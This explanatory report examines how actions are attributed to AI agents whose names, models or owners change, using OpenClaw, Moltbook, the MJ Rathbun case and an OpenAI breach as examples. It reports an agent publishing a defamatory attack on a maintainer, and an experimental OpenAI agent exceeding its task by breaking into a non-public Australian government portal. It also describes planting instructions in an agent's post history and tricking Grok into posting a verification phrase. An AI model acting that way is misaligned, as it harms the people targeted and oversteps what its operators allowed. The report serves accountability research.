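# Attributing actions to AI agents whose names, models and owners change

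## What is an agent instance, and what can change around it?

An AI agent is a software system in which a trained AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service, with limited human supervision. Attributing an action means establishing which agent took it and who operated or authorised that agent. This matters when an agent sends a fraudulent message, deletes a database or spends money that nobody meant it to spend, because someone then has to explain the action, repair the damage or pay for it. Investigators can usually identify a person who has changed name or employer because the person's body stays the same. An agent has no body, and the people who run it can rename it, move it to another model, duplicate it or sell it while its accounts and history carry over.

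*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) holds that the first legal question after an AI causes harm is "Which AI Did It?" Answering it requires specifying what "AI" refers to, since the word can mean a trained model, a commercial product or a single running program.

### The parts of an agent

An agent instance is built around a model, which takes text in and produces text out. The model has no memory between calls, and it can output a request to use a tool but cannot run one. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, schedules and instructions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, reserves "harness" for the part that calls the model and runs its tools, and uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions. The glossary acknowledges that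 many developers use "harness" for everything except the model. This broader usage is enough for most questions of attribution.

The remaining parts are often ordinary files. OpenClaw is a harness that people can run on their own computers. Its documentation page *Agent workspace* describes one text file for the agent's name, another for its persona and tone, and a third for its operating instructions. Memory consists of a log file for each day and an optional file of long-term notes. Configuration and login details are stored in a separate directory. The agent also needs a machine to run on and accounts for contacting people.

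Three roles belong to people or organisations. The operator runs the agent and can configure or stop it. The developer makes the model or the harness. The principal is the party on whose authority the agent acts, and may also be the operator.

Suppose Rosa owns a bicycle shop and runs an agent named Wren, which orders spare parts and answers customers' email. One company developed Wren's model and another developed its harness. Rosa is the operator and, for the shop's own orders, the principal. When she lets a cycling club buy parts through Wren, the club becomes the principal for those purchases and Rosa remains the operator.

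In March Rosa renames the agent Finch by editing one file. Its email address, wholesaler account and memory stay the same. In May the model's provider has an outage and the harness switches to another company's model, possibly without Rosa noticing. Real harnesses do this. OpenClaw can work through a list of fallback models when a provider fails, unless the user has explicitly chosen a model for the session, and Nous Research's *Fallback Providers* describes a harness, Hermes Agent, that changes provider and model mid-session. In July Rosa buys a new computer and copies the agent's directories across. With OpenClaw, copying two directories preserves the settings, access keys and conversation history. In September she sells the shop to Tomas, who takes over the computer and the passwords, and the wholesaler sees the same customer as before. In October Tomas opens a second shop and copies the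 directories to a second computer. There are now two agents named Finch, with the same logins and the same memories up to that day.

Some developers now build agents from easily separable parts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service with three components that engineers can each replace without disturbing the others: a session, which is an append-only log of everything that happened; a harness; and a sandbox, where the agent runs code. If a harness crashes, a new one retrieves the log by its session number and resumes from the last event. One agent can also pass a sandbox to another. An investigator who has only a machine's address or a process number would therefore learn little about which agent was at work, so the session log is the better starting point.

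*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) treats an agent's identity record, memory and "body" (code, prompts, tools and policies) as lasting, and its model, harness, host and chat accounts as replaceable. Zhao and Zhao moved an established agent to another host, to a different model and harness, and to a different chat application, and its identity record, memory and task numbers survived each move. They say this shows mechanical continuity but does not establish that the agent behaved the same afterwards. Whether it is still the same agent after such a move is also disputed.

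### One user and one history

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running AI system its own ID. It defines an instance as something that "corresponds to a user and a history of interaction". One person's chat session is an instance of ChatGPT, which is itself a system, meaning a model together with the software that runs it. The paper compares an instance to a particular Boeing 747 and a system to the 747 as a type of aircraft.

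The definition sets an instance's boundaries by cause and effect. Two instances of one system may behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, because an attacker hijacked one of them, or because one malfunctioned. An instance's own past is therefore relevant to its next action, but another instance's past normally isn't unless the two interact or use something they share, such as a bank account. In the fuller version of the definition, the user is the *initial* user, who may be a person, a group or another piece of software, and the history begins when the system first loads for that user. On this reading, Rosa's sale of the shop does not end the instance. She remains its initial user although Tomas now controls it, so the definition can identify the agent without specifying who was running it on a given day.

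The definition is clear enough for a chat that starts, runs and stops. It is less clear for agents that last, first of all because they have memory. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their basic definition leaves memory out, and elsewhere they tie an instance to a context window, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at once. Wren opens a fresh session every morning and reads its notes from the day before, so Rosa has a new instance each day if we count by context window, but only one if we count by the history that shapes the agent's conduct. The second count is more useful to an investigator, because a false statement that enters the notes through a customer's email on Monday can distort an order on Thursday. In this sense, an agent instance is one particular running agent with its own history of interaction, including the memory it carries between sessions. The boundary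 is still unclear when several agents or several people write to one memory. OpenClaw, for example, lets trusted local users share a workspace and the memory files in it.

An agent can also start subagents to handle parts of a task, each with its own model and instructions. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a model whose maker advertises swarms of up to 100 subagents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes subagents that work under the direction of the agent that created them, and often disappear when the task is complete, from copies that persist and take on work of their own. According to the paper, an agent can currently create either kind without any registration or record of the legal authority under which the new agent acts. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, a subagent is an instance whose user is another program. To trace a subagent's action to a human, an investigator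 has to follow the delegation chain, the recorded sequence by which authority passed from a principal to an agent and on to further agents. The investigator can't follow the chain past a step that nobody recorded.

When parallel copies share a past and then diverge, Chan and colleagues treat them as separate instances and suggest linking each to its ancestor. They admit that a user can defeat the link by pasting the old inputs into a new session by hand. Under this rule, the agents for Tomas's two shops are separate instances from the day of the copying, with a common history before it. The rule does not help the wholesaler decide which of the two placed an order, since, as Zhao and Zhao observe, both copies of a directory contain the same identifier.

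Philosophers also disagree about the unit. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes several candidates David Chalmers has considered for what a person talks to when talking to a language model, including the model, the hardware running it over some period, the model as it runs in one conversation (a "virtual instance"), and a "thread", in which successive virtual instances take over the same conversation. An outage like the one in May, if it happened mid-conversation, would result in two virtual instances and one thread. In such cases, Chalmers chooses the thread, while the paper favors the virtual instance. An investigator doesn't have to settle where minds are located, but still needs a log that shows when the model changed.

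### Four questions inside "who did it?"

Suppose the wholesaler receives an order for 400 wheels from Finch's account in November, and the shop wants to return the wheels. The question "Who ordered these?" combines four questions.

1. **Which instance acted?** It may have been the agent in the first shop, its copy in the second, or a subagent of either.
2. **Which software did it run?** The answer covers the model, the harness and the instructions in force at that moment, and it bears on whether a developer's product was defective.
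3. **Who operated it?** In November this was Tomas. For an order from August it would have been Rosa.
4. **Who authorised it?** The cycling club may have asked for four wheels, or for nothing at all.

An answer to one of these questions can easily be mistaken for an answer to another. In an invented case from Arbel and colleagues, federal investigators trace unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network to a home full of cooperating AI agents. The logs contain an entry from an agent identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody claims. Even if that label were accurate, it would identify only a piece of software, not one running agent, and it would be a poor reason to blame the company that made the model.

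Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity ties an agent's action to a human principal, which roughly covers the third and fourth questions. Thick identity sorts agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can impose consequences on the agents themselves. This is more demanding than the first question and somewhat different from it. For example, seventeen copies that pursue one shared goal are seventeen instances, but might count as a single agent in the thick sense. To trace the wheels, the wholesaler needs to identify the instance and the people behind it, but doesn't need a theory of the agent's goals.

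The same confusion arose at IETF 127, a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reported that participants did not always distinguish the identity of a piece of software from that of one instance of it. She adds that a service may not need to identify an agent at all, depending on the problem it is trying to solve.

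Each kind of change tends to obscure a different question.

| Change | What usually carries over | Question it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| New name | Accounts, memory, model | Which instance acted, because older records bear the old name |
| New model | Name, accounts, memory | Which software it ran |
| New host machine | Name, accounts, memory | Which instance acted, if the evidence is a network address |
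| New operator | Name, accounts, memory, model | Who operated it at the time |
| Copied agent | Everything, twice over | Which instance acted |
| New subagent | Some of the parent's access | Who authorised it |

### Identifiers, credentials and keys

An identifier is a string that refers to one entity, such as a name, an account number or a serial number. It proves nothing by itself, since anyone can type "Finch" into a form. A credential is something an agent presents to prove a claim about itself, such as a password, a token or a key. Authentication means checking the credential, and authorisation means deciding what its holder may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists separate questions for identification, authentication and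 authorisation. It has a further heading for tamper-proof logs and "non-repudiation", meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny an action later. One question is whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task. NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, is still collecting comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is now the page's term for AI).

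A service can authenticate and authorise a request correctly and still leave no way to attribute it afterwards. The usual reason, given in NIST's *Back to the Future*, is that many agents use an API key, in effect a long password for software, or a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. The service's log then shows only that someone used the key or token. If a person has lent an agent their own login, the log shows the agent's actions as that person's.

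Accountability is the ability to make some person or organisation explain an action, repair the damage or pay for it, and it can succeed or fail independently of attribution. Investigators may identify an operator beyond doubt, only to find that the operator is bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction. The wholesaler can bill Tomas without learning which agent ordered the wheels, because he runs both shops.

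Stronger credentials use cryptographic tools. A *key pair* is two mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a *digital signature*. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. Unlike a password, the private key never has to leave its owner's machine. A *hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a file of any length. Changing one letter changes the hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically infeasible, so a company that publishes the hash of today's log cannot alter that log later without the change being detectable.

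You can't tell from a public key alone who owns it. A *certificate* is a statement, signed by a third party that others already trust, that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. Web browsers use certificates to confirm that a site controls its address. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar way to guard against forged agent IDs, in which the ID's author signs it and a trusted third party verifies who owns the key. An *attestation* is a signed statement, often made by hardware, about which software is running on a machine, so it addresses the second of the four questions.

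All of these tools link an action to a key, but linking the key to an agent or a person depends on who holds it. If Rosa stored Wren's private key among the files that Tomas later copied, the wholesaler cannot tell his two agents' signatures apart. A certificate that links the key to Rosa's name will keep passing the wholesaler's checks after the sale until it expires or someone revokes it.

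## What happened when agents were renamed, sold or impersonated?

The OpenClaw harness and Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, changed names or owners in early 2026, and both attracted impersonators. Many of the agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw. OpenClaw's creator took a job at OpenAI, and Moltbook's founders sold the site where agents held accounts, but the agents stayed with their operators, so neither case involved the sale of a running agent like Finch.

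### From Clawdbot to OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, a software developer, started OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawd, later Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. The post announcing the project's present name says that Anthropic's lawyers "politely asked us to reconsider". Anthropic wanted to avoid confusion with Claude, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot in late January 2026 and OpenClaw a few days later.

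When an X account changes its handle, it keeps its posts and followers, but anyone can take the old handle. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger describes trying to keep the old handle by opening two browser windows, one to give the project's account its new handle and one to move the old handle to an empty account of his own. Someone took the old handle in the roughly five seconds between the two clicks. He then mistakenly renamed his personal account on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, and lost that name in about 30 seconds. He also lost a package name on npm, a public library from which programmers install software, because he had reserved an account there but not the package.

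Steinberger says that the new holders spread malware from both the old X handle and his old GitHub name, and also used the X handle to promote crypto tokens. Malwarebytes' *Clawdbot’s rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign* (2026), an investigation by a security company, also reports that attackers seized both names within seconds, but it describes the GitHub name as the project's, not Steinberger's. Steinberger needed help from acquaintances at GitHub and X to undo the damage, which took a few hours at GitHub and about a day at X. Scammers meanwhile launched a cryptocurrency called $CLAWD. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, it reached a market value of US$16 million as buyers took it for a stake in the project. Steinberger called it a scam and said he would "never do a coin".

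After the seizures, the project's former name no longer identified its developer. A newcomer who followed a link in an older article could reach a stranger posting under that name. The seizures did not alter any agent that was already running. An agent installed in December, for example, kept its memory, keys and operator.

Other impersonators used names similar to the project's instead of its old ones. Malwarebytes found three such web domains and a similarly named copy of the project's code on GitHub. A polished website named Steinberger as its author and displayed the real project's 61,500 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. Some of its links led to the genuine documentation and others to the copied code. Stefan Dasic, who investigated, audited the copy and found no malicious code. He believes it was preparation for a later attack, in which a routine update would deliver malware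 to people who had already given the software access to their keys and messages. He did not find such an update.

Such an update would cause problems for attribution as well as security. The agent would keep its name, memory and operator while running software from an unknown author, and an operator who told investigators "I run OpenClaw" would be honestly mistaken. In terms of the four questions, investigators could easily identify the operator but could also easily misidentify the software.

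Steinberger prepared the second rename in secret. He and a few contributors listed every name they had to claim, invented decoys and watched X for any mention of "OpenClaw". He says almost everything worked, although someone copied the new website and used the copy to spread malware. Steinberger, who admits he has not researched trademark law in any depth, also says the trademark settlement requires him to hand the old domains to Anthropic and bars him from redirecting visitors. People who follow an old link will therefore find an error page, search for the project and perhaps land on a malicious copy. The case suggests that a remedy for confusion between two companies' names can make it harder to connect a project's old name with its new one.

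### Who develops OpenClaw now?

In February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. Mijares Torres (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the company would keep supporting OpenClaw as an open-source project. By the summer the foundation was a US non-profit with full-time staff. In its announcement, OpenClaw lists OpenAI among its major donors and says that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". Steinberger also leads Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on improvements to the shared code. In late November, The New Stack interviewed Vincent Koc as the foundation's chief architect in *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

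OpenAI hired the creator and funds the project, but the foundation is its steward. If someone suspects a fault in the harness, "the developer" could now mean the foundation, the OpenAI employee who makes the technical decisions, or the volunteers who wrote the relevant code. The foundation has set up a council whose subjects include agent identity.

None of this changed who operated any given agent, and knowing the code's new steward doesn't help identify the people who run it. MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a volunteer programmer, ran on OpenClaw (Willison, 2026), and its operator is anonymous.

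### Moltbook's exposed keys

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had written none of its code and had left that to AI. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that anyone could read and change the site's main database without logging in. The database held about 1.5 million API tokens (the agents' credentials for Moltbook), 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of these conversations contained working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys.

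Wiz contacted Schlicht on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last known security hole a little over three hours later. The first repair protected the tokens, but for more than an hour afterwards visitors could still edit other people's posts. Wiz confirmed that such edits were possible by changing a live post.

Jameson O'Reilly, a hacker who tests systems for weaknesses, had independently found the same flaw. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* made his discovery public. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media's reporters checked the exposure and, with O'Reilly's permission, altered his Moltbook account to demonstrate a takeover.

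In this case, the name still identified the right account, but the token no longer identified a single agent. A token works for anyone who holds it, so a takeover by an outsider would have been difficult to find in Moltbook's records alone. Wiz does not describe any such takeover, saying only that the flaw "raises questions about the integrity of all platform content" from the period of exposure.

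O'Reilly also warned in Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare* that agents on Moltbook read and trust their own earlier posts, so someone holding an agent's token could steer its later behaviour by planting instructions in its post history. The logs would correctly record that the agent took the later action on its operator's machine, with its operator's credentials, but they would not show who planted the instructions.

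O'Reilly warned that replacing the tokens would lock agents out, because Moltbook might have no other way to reach their owners. Moltbook reset every token before it reopened on 3 February, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. The reset shut out anyone who held a copied token, but it did not establish who had written the earlier posts.

### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but Wiz found about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, or one for every 88 agents. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register accounts. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, told Nolan that he could have registered a million agents in minutes (*Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, 2026).

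Moltbook asked owners to verify an agent by publishing a post on X, and O'Reilly told Gizmodo that owners had done this for only a little over 16,000 accounts. If his count is right, about 99% of the accounts had no confirmed owner, and the average of 88 agents per owner is a poor guide to how many a typical owner ran. The database also exposed the codes that owners used to claim their agents. O'Reilly said an attacker could have claimed any of the unverified accounts before its real owner did, in which case Moltbook would have recorded the wrong person as the owner.

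Even a verified account showed only that somebody controlled a certain X account, not that an AI wrote the posts. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, told Nolan that "there is no clear identity." Wiz found that a person could post as an "agent" with an ordinary web request, and Gizmodo reported that someone had published a tool for doing so.

### How much of Moltbook was human?

Many of the most widely shared comments on Moltbook came from people posing as bots, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026). *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a Tsinghua University paper, is the most detailed attempt to measure human involvement, covering 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over the site's first fourteen days.

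Li's method relies on the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at set intervals, which on Moltbook were at least four hours, and the agent then reads the site and may post, but a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between each agent's posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li labelled agents below 0.5 autonomous and those above 1.0 human-influenced.

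Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. The 5,387 human-influenced agents are only about a tenth of all the agents in the data, because Li left out the 82% that had posted fewer than five times.

Li tested the method using the shutdown that followed the exposure. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li reads this as evidence that irregular agents had people behind them who hurried back. But a person had to reconnect every agent, so the result could also reflect which owners were paying attention, regardless of who had been writing the posts. Elsewhere in the paper, Li contradicts that reading by saying that autonomous agents resumed first because they needed no manual work. The paper also gives two start dates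 for the shutdown, 31 January and 1 February, and only the later one fits the stated length of 44 hours.

Timing can mislead in both directions. An agent that wakes every four hours and has a one-in-four chance of posting each time would score about 0.87 and count as unclear, even though nobody had intervened. A person who prompted an agent on a fixed schedule would make it look autonomous. Li acknowledges the second problem, and also that there were no posts of known origin to check the labels against. Two other possible signs of human control, promotional wording and the characteristics of the owner's X account, were not significantly associated with the timing scores. The 54.8% is best treated as a rough indication that people often intervened, not as a count of human impostors, because the method cannot distinguish a person who tells an agent what to post from a person who posts without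 an agent.

If Rosa tells Wren to publish a joke about the end of the world, Wren is the instance that posted it and Rosa is its operator and principal. If she types the joke herself and sends it under Wren's name, no agent acted, and Wren's session log would not show the post. In both cases Rosa is the person to ask, if somebody can connect the account to her.

Li's evidence of one group controlling several accounts is stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of those collected in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. This looks like a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities to pose as many parties. Li first concludes that a single person ran all four accounts, but later reports that the comments varied more than expected, which could mean several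 operators or deliberately varied instructions. A further 174,282 comments, 39% of the total, had no author's name.

### Meta buys the registry

On 10 March 2026 Meta said it had agreed to buy Moltbook and that Moltbook's team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI division, Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported. The companies did not disclose the price. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) quoted a Meta spokesperson praising the founders' "always-on directory" for connecting agents. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quoted a post by Meta's Vishal Shah, who described Moltbook as "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners".

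That description is hard to reconcile with the evidence from five weeks earlier. If O'Reilly's figures still held in March, it was true of about one account in a hundred. Moltbook may have improved its checks since then, and Shah may have been describing the design more than the existing accounts. A registry of this kind would help answer the third of the four questions, who operated the agent, but only where an X handle can be traced to a real person.

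The agents kept the same operators after the sale, but the buyer gained control of the records that link agents to owners, so an investigator would have to request those records from the buyer. The Decoder reported that existing customers could continue to use Moltbook "temporarily". If a platform closes, an agent whose only link to its owner is a record on that platform could lose that link.

### Claiming to be a known company's agent

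O'Reilly also impersonated Grok, a chatbot made by xAI that posts on X under its own account. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* reports that O'Reilly, as an experiment, tricked Grok into posting the phrase that Moltbook used to confirm ownership, and so obtained a verified account named Grok-1. Moltbook's check worked as designed, since the phrase did appear on Grok's account. But the check was reliable only if an account's posts reflected its owner's wishes, which is not the case when a chatbot writes the posts and strangers can talk to it.

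Ordinary websites have a similar weakness. Software that requests a web page normally sends a short line of text naming itself, and the sender can write any name there. A site that relies on that line to admit a well-known company's agent will also admit an impostor using the same name. Companies have begun to add cryptographic signatures to their agents' requests, but only some requests are signed. Meta started signing some requests from its Muse agent and one of its web crawlers around 12 October 2026, according to DataDome findings described in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). Most genuine Muse requests are still unsigned, so a site can't treat an unsigned request in Muse's name as fake. An impostor could therefore pass as Muse, though this doesn't show that anyone has.

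### Four kinds of impersonation

The cases fall into four kinds, with different links broken and different strengths of evidence.

| Kind | Case | Broken link | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name taken over | Clawdbot's old X and GitHub names | From the name to the developer | Misuse: token promotion and, by Steinberger's account, malware |
| Credentials exposed | Moltbook's API tokens | From the token to one agent | Possible misuse: researchers and reporters demonstrated access |
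| A human posing as an agent | Posts on Moltbook | From the post to any agent at all | Actual posing, on an unknown scale |
| A false claim to be a known product | The copied OpenClaw site | From the product's name to its maker | Actual deception, but no malware in the copied code |
| A false claim to be a known product | Grok-1 | From the product's name to its maker | An experiment |
| A false claim to be a known product | Web requests in Muse's name | From the product's name to its maker | Possible misuse only |

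Investigators can often tell afterwards whether someone was using a stolen name. X and GitHub give each account a number that stays the same when the visible name changes, so a record that includes the number still distinguishes the project from whoever took its old handle. A false claim to be a known product is fairly easy to settle if the real company cooperates, since it can check whether the site or request was its own.

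Exposed credentials are harder to deal with because an impostor who uses them leaves the same entries in the service's records as the genuine agent. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the operator's session log, which shows whether the agent made the post. Moltbook had no confirmed owner for most of its accounts, so the investigator usually would not have known whom to ask for that log.

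## How far can an action be traced when the agent has no verified identity?

When nobody has confirmed who owns an agent, an investigator has to start from its public actions and work backwards. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, did this in February 2026 after an agent called MJ Rathbun attacked him in a blog post. He found good evidence that an agent was involved and obtained a partial account of its software, but its operator is still anonymous.

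### The post about Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Outsiders can propose changes to it on GitHub by opening a *pull request*, which a maintainer accepts or closes. Willison (2026) reports that an account named crabby-rathbun opened a pull request for a small speed improvement, in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". The change was clearly AI-generated, and the account's profile displayed the crab and lobster emoji popular among OpenClaw users. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog that accused him of prejudice.

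The post ran to about 1,100 words and contained obvious factual errors. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh investigated in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his site, The Shamblog. At first he had an account name, a blog and the agent's description of itself as an OpenClaw agent, none of which identified a person.

He contrasts this with a mistake by Ars Technica, whose senior AI reporter used AI while covering the story and published invented quotations attributed to him. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, and more than 1,300 commenters knew who to complain to. Nobody could hold Rathbun's operator to account in this way.

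### 59 hours of activity

Robert Lehmann answered Shambaugh's request for forensic help with a spreadsheet showing how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh then collected and published a fuller set of data. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch.

One person could hardly keep up that pace without sleep, so the record is good evidence that software was operating the account. It is weaker evidence about any single post, because the operator could have sent the agent an instruction in the seventh hour without interrupting the pattern. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, which can sometimes suggest an operator's time zone. But the agent often replied to other people, so he thinks the plot mostly reflected when GitHub users in the United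 States were awake.

The agent's own account was unreliable. In a later GitHub comment, it wrote that its operator had told it after the matplotlib incident to stop wasting effort on arguments. The same comment named the operator as "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which is the agent's own name. Shambaugh advised against relying heavily on the comment.

### The operator's account

An anonymous person came forward in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh quotes and analyses the statement in a later post, available in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

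The operator said they wanted to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine and gave the agent its own accounts, which kept their personal data away from it. They told it to schedule its own reminders to check GitHub, propose changes, answer comments and blog about its work. Their messages were usually five to ten words long, such as "respond how you want". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. When the agent told them about the angry reaction, they replied that it should "act more professional". They did not explain why they left it running for six days after the attack.

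The operator also switched among several models from different providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. An investigator would first have to find out which companies to ask, and Shambaugh does not name the model that wrote the attack. The fullest record was presumably on the operator's virtual machine, but Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond the agent's actions on GitHub. If the operator had used hardware attestation, it might have shown which harness was running on that machine.

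The operator published the agent's instruction file, SOUL.md, which OpenClaw agents read at the start of each session. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down", along with the line "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, as it contained none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training.

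The agent published the same text, except for the last several lines, in its own post. But the file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared or changed. A copy published after the event therefore can't establish what the file contained when the agent wrote the attack, which is why Shambaugh had asked for the file's history. The operator also said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, so other accounts' posts may have influenced what it wrote into the file.

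### Three explanations

Shambaugh set out three explanations and put odds on each.

| Explanation | Odds | Did a running agent write the post? | Who chose to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction | 75% | Yes | Nobody instructed it |
| The operator ordered or approved the post | 20% | Yes | The operator |
| A person posed as an agent | 5% | No | That person |

Much of the evidence that the agent acted without direction comes from its output. The pull request, the attack and the apology all fell within the 59 hours, and the agent produced researched posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have written them. The posts also had common marks of AI writing, such as heavy use of bold type and lists. The operator's statement, by contrast, had spelling mistakes and wandered from point to point. It used curly apostrophes where the agent's posts used straight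 ones, which suggests that a person wrote it in a word processor. The agent launched no further attacks, which doesn't fit well with an operator who wanted to cause trouble.

Under this explanation, Shambaugh says, the operator may have written a combative instruction file, or the agent may have made the file combative through repeated edits. The misspelling in "Your a scientific programming God!" suggests a human author, while other lines read as if a model wrote them. He thinks a mixture of the two is most likely.

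The case that the operator directed the attack depends on opportunity and on doubts about the operator's account. The operator could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours. They waited six days to come forward and gave what Shambaugh considers a half-hearted apology. They may have invented the whole statement, including the instruction file. One sentence in the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", although the surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing. Somebody launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency token an hour or two after the story spread on the forum Hacker News. That could be a motive, but Shambaugh thinks it more likely that unconnected opportunists launched the token.

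Shambaugh thinks it least likely that a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot by hand. He notes in favour of this explanation that no agent had been known to do such a thing before. He also cites Li's 54% figure for Moltbook, but that is not a count of human impostors and adds little support.

The odds are one careful person's judgement, not a calculation, and the evidence behind them varies in quality. GitHub recorded the timing independently of the operator, but the agreement between the two copies of the instruction file adds little because the operator had access to both the file and the blog. Without the operator's testimony, the evidence that software ran the account is still strong, but the evidence that nobody told it to attack is much weaker.

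The first two explanations differ on who authorised the post, but not on which instance acted or who operated it. Shambaugh's 75% therefore matters for how much blame the operator deserves, but it doesn't help anyone find them. Shambaugh did find clues to the operator's location and demographic group, but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. He also asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. Identity checks by GitHub or the model providers might have exposed the operator, depending on what those companies ask of their customers.

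### Posting a key from the agent's account

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had asked people running OpenClaw agents to check whether Rathbun was theirs. He proposed a test that anyone who claimed it could take anonymously. The claimant would send him a string that nobody else would guess, then post the same string from one of Rathbun's accounts. An impostor couldn't post from the account, and anyone who copied the string after it appeared there would be too late, because Shambaugh would already have the first message.

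The test shows that the claimant can get a chosen string onto the account today, but not who controlled the account when the attack appeared, let alone who wrote it. Someone who stole the password last week would pass. So might a stranger who got the agent to post the string, as O'Reilly did with Grok.

A new name or model for Rosa's agent would not affect the result, because the login stays the same. After a sale, however, the buyer would pass and the seller, who ran the agent when it acted, would fail. If the seller had made a copy before the sale, both could pass.

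Rathbun's operator published their statement on the agent's blog, which is roughly as strong as evidence as posting a key. To link themselves to the attack, they would need evidence fixed at the time of the attack. A provider's record of the request that produced the text would help, as would a session log whose hash the operator had published before the dispute began.

### A break-in traced from the developer's side

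In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI discovered the break-in from its own records, so nobody had to search for the operator.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's explanation. The company was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of its usual safeguards. The model's task was to work out from published statistics how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in communities across Victoria. The figure proved hard to find, and the model discovered a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that Services Australia runs, and looked through technical information and source code for the answer.

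Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 am, after failing to reach non-public data at another agency |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems to Services Australia |
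| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the vulnerability exists |

OpenAI found the activity through a review of billions of old training and evaluation runs, which it began after its agents breached Hugging Face in July and might not have done otherwise. The prime minister's office learned of the Medicare incident nine days after OpenAI's email. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told two of the other agencies even later, on 18 and 24 September.

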